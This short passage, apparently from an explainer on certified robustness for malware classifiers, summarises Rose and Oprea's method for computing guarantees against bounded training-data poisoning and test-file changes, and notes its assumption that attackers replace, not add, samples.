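Rose and Oprea offer a more flexible way to calculate guarantees. The vendor sets separate limits on how many training samples the attacker can change, how much those samples' features and labels can change, and how much the tested file can change. The method then calculates which combinations of these changes the model can withstand, for several kinds of random sampling and noise. A vendor could use it to describe an attacker who can edit only certain features by limited amounts. However, the method assumes the attacker replaces existing training samples and can't add new ones, so the guarantee would need adapting to cover ordinary uploads to a malware feed.
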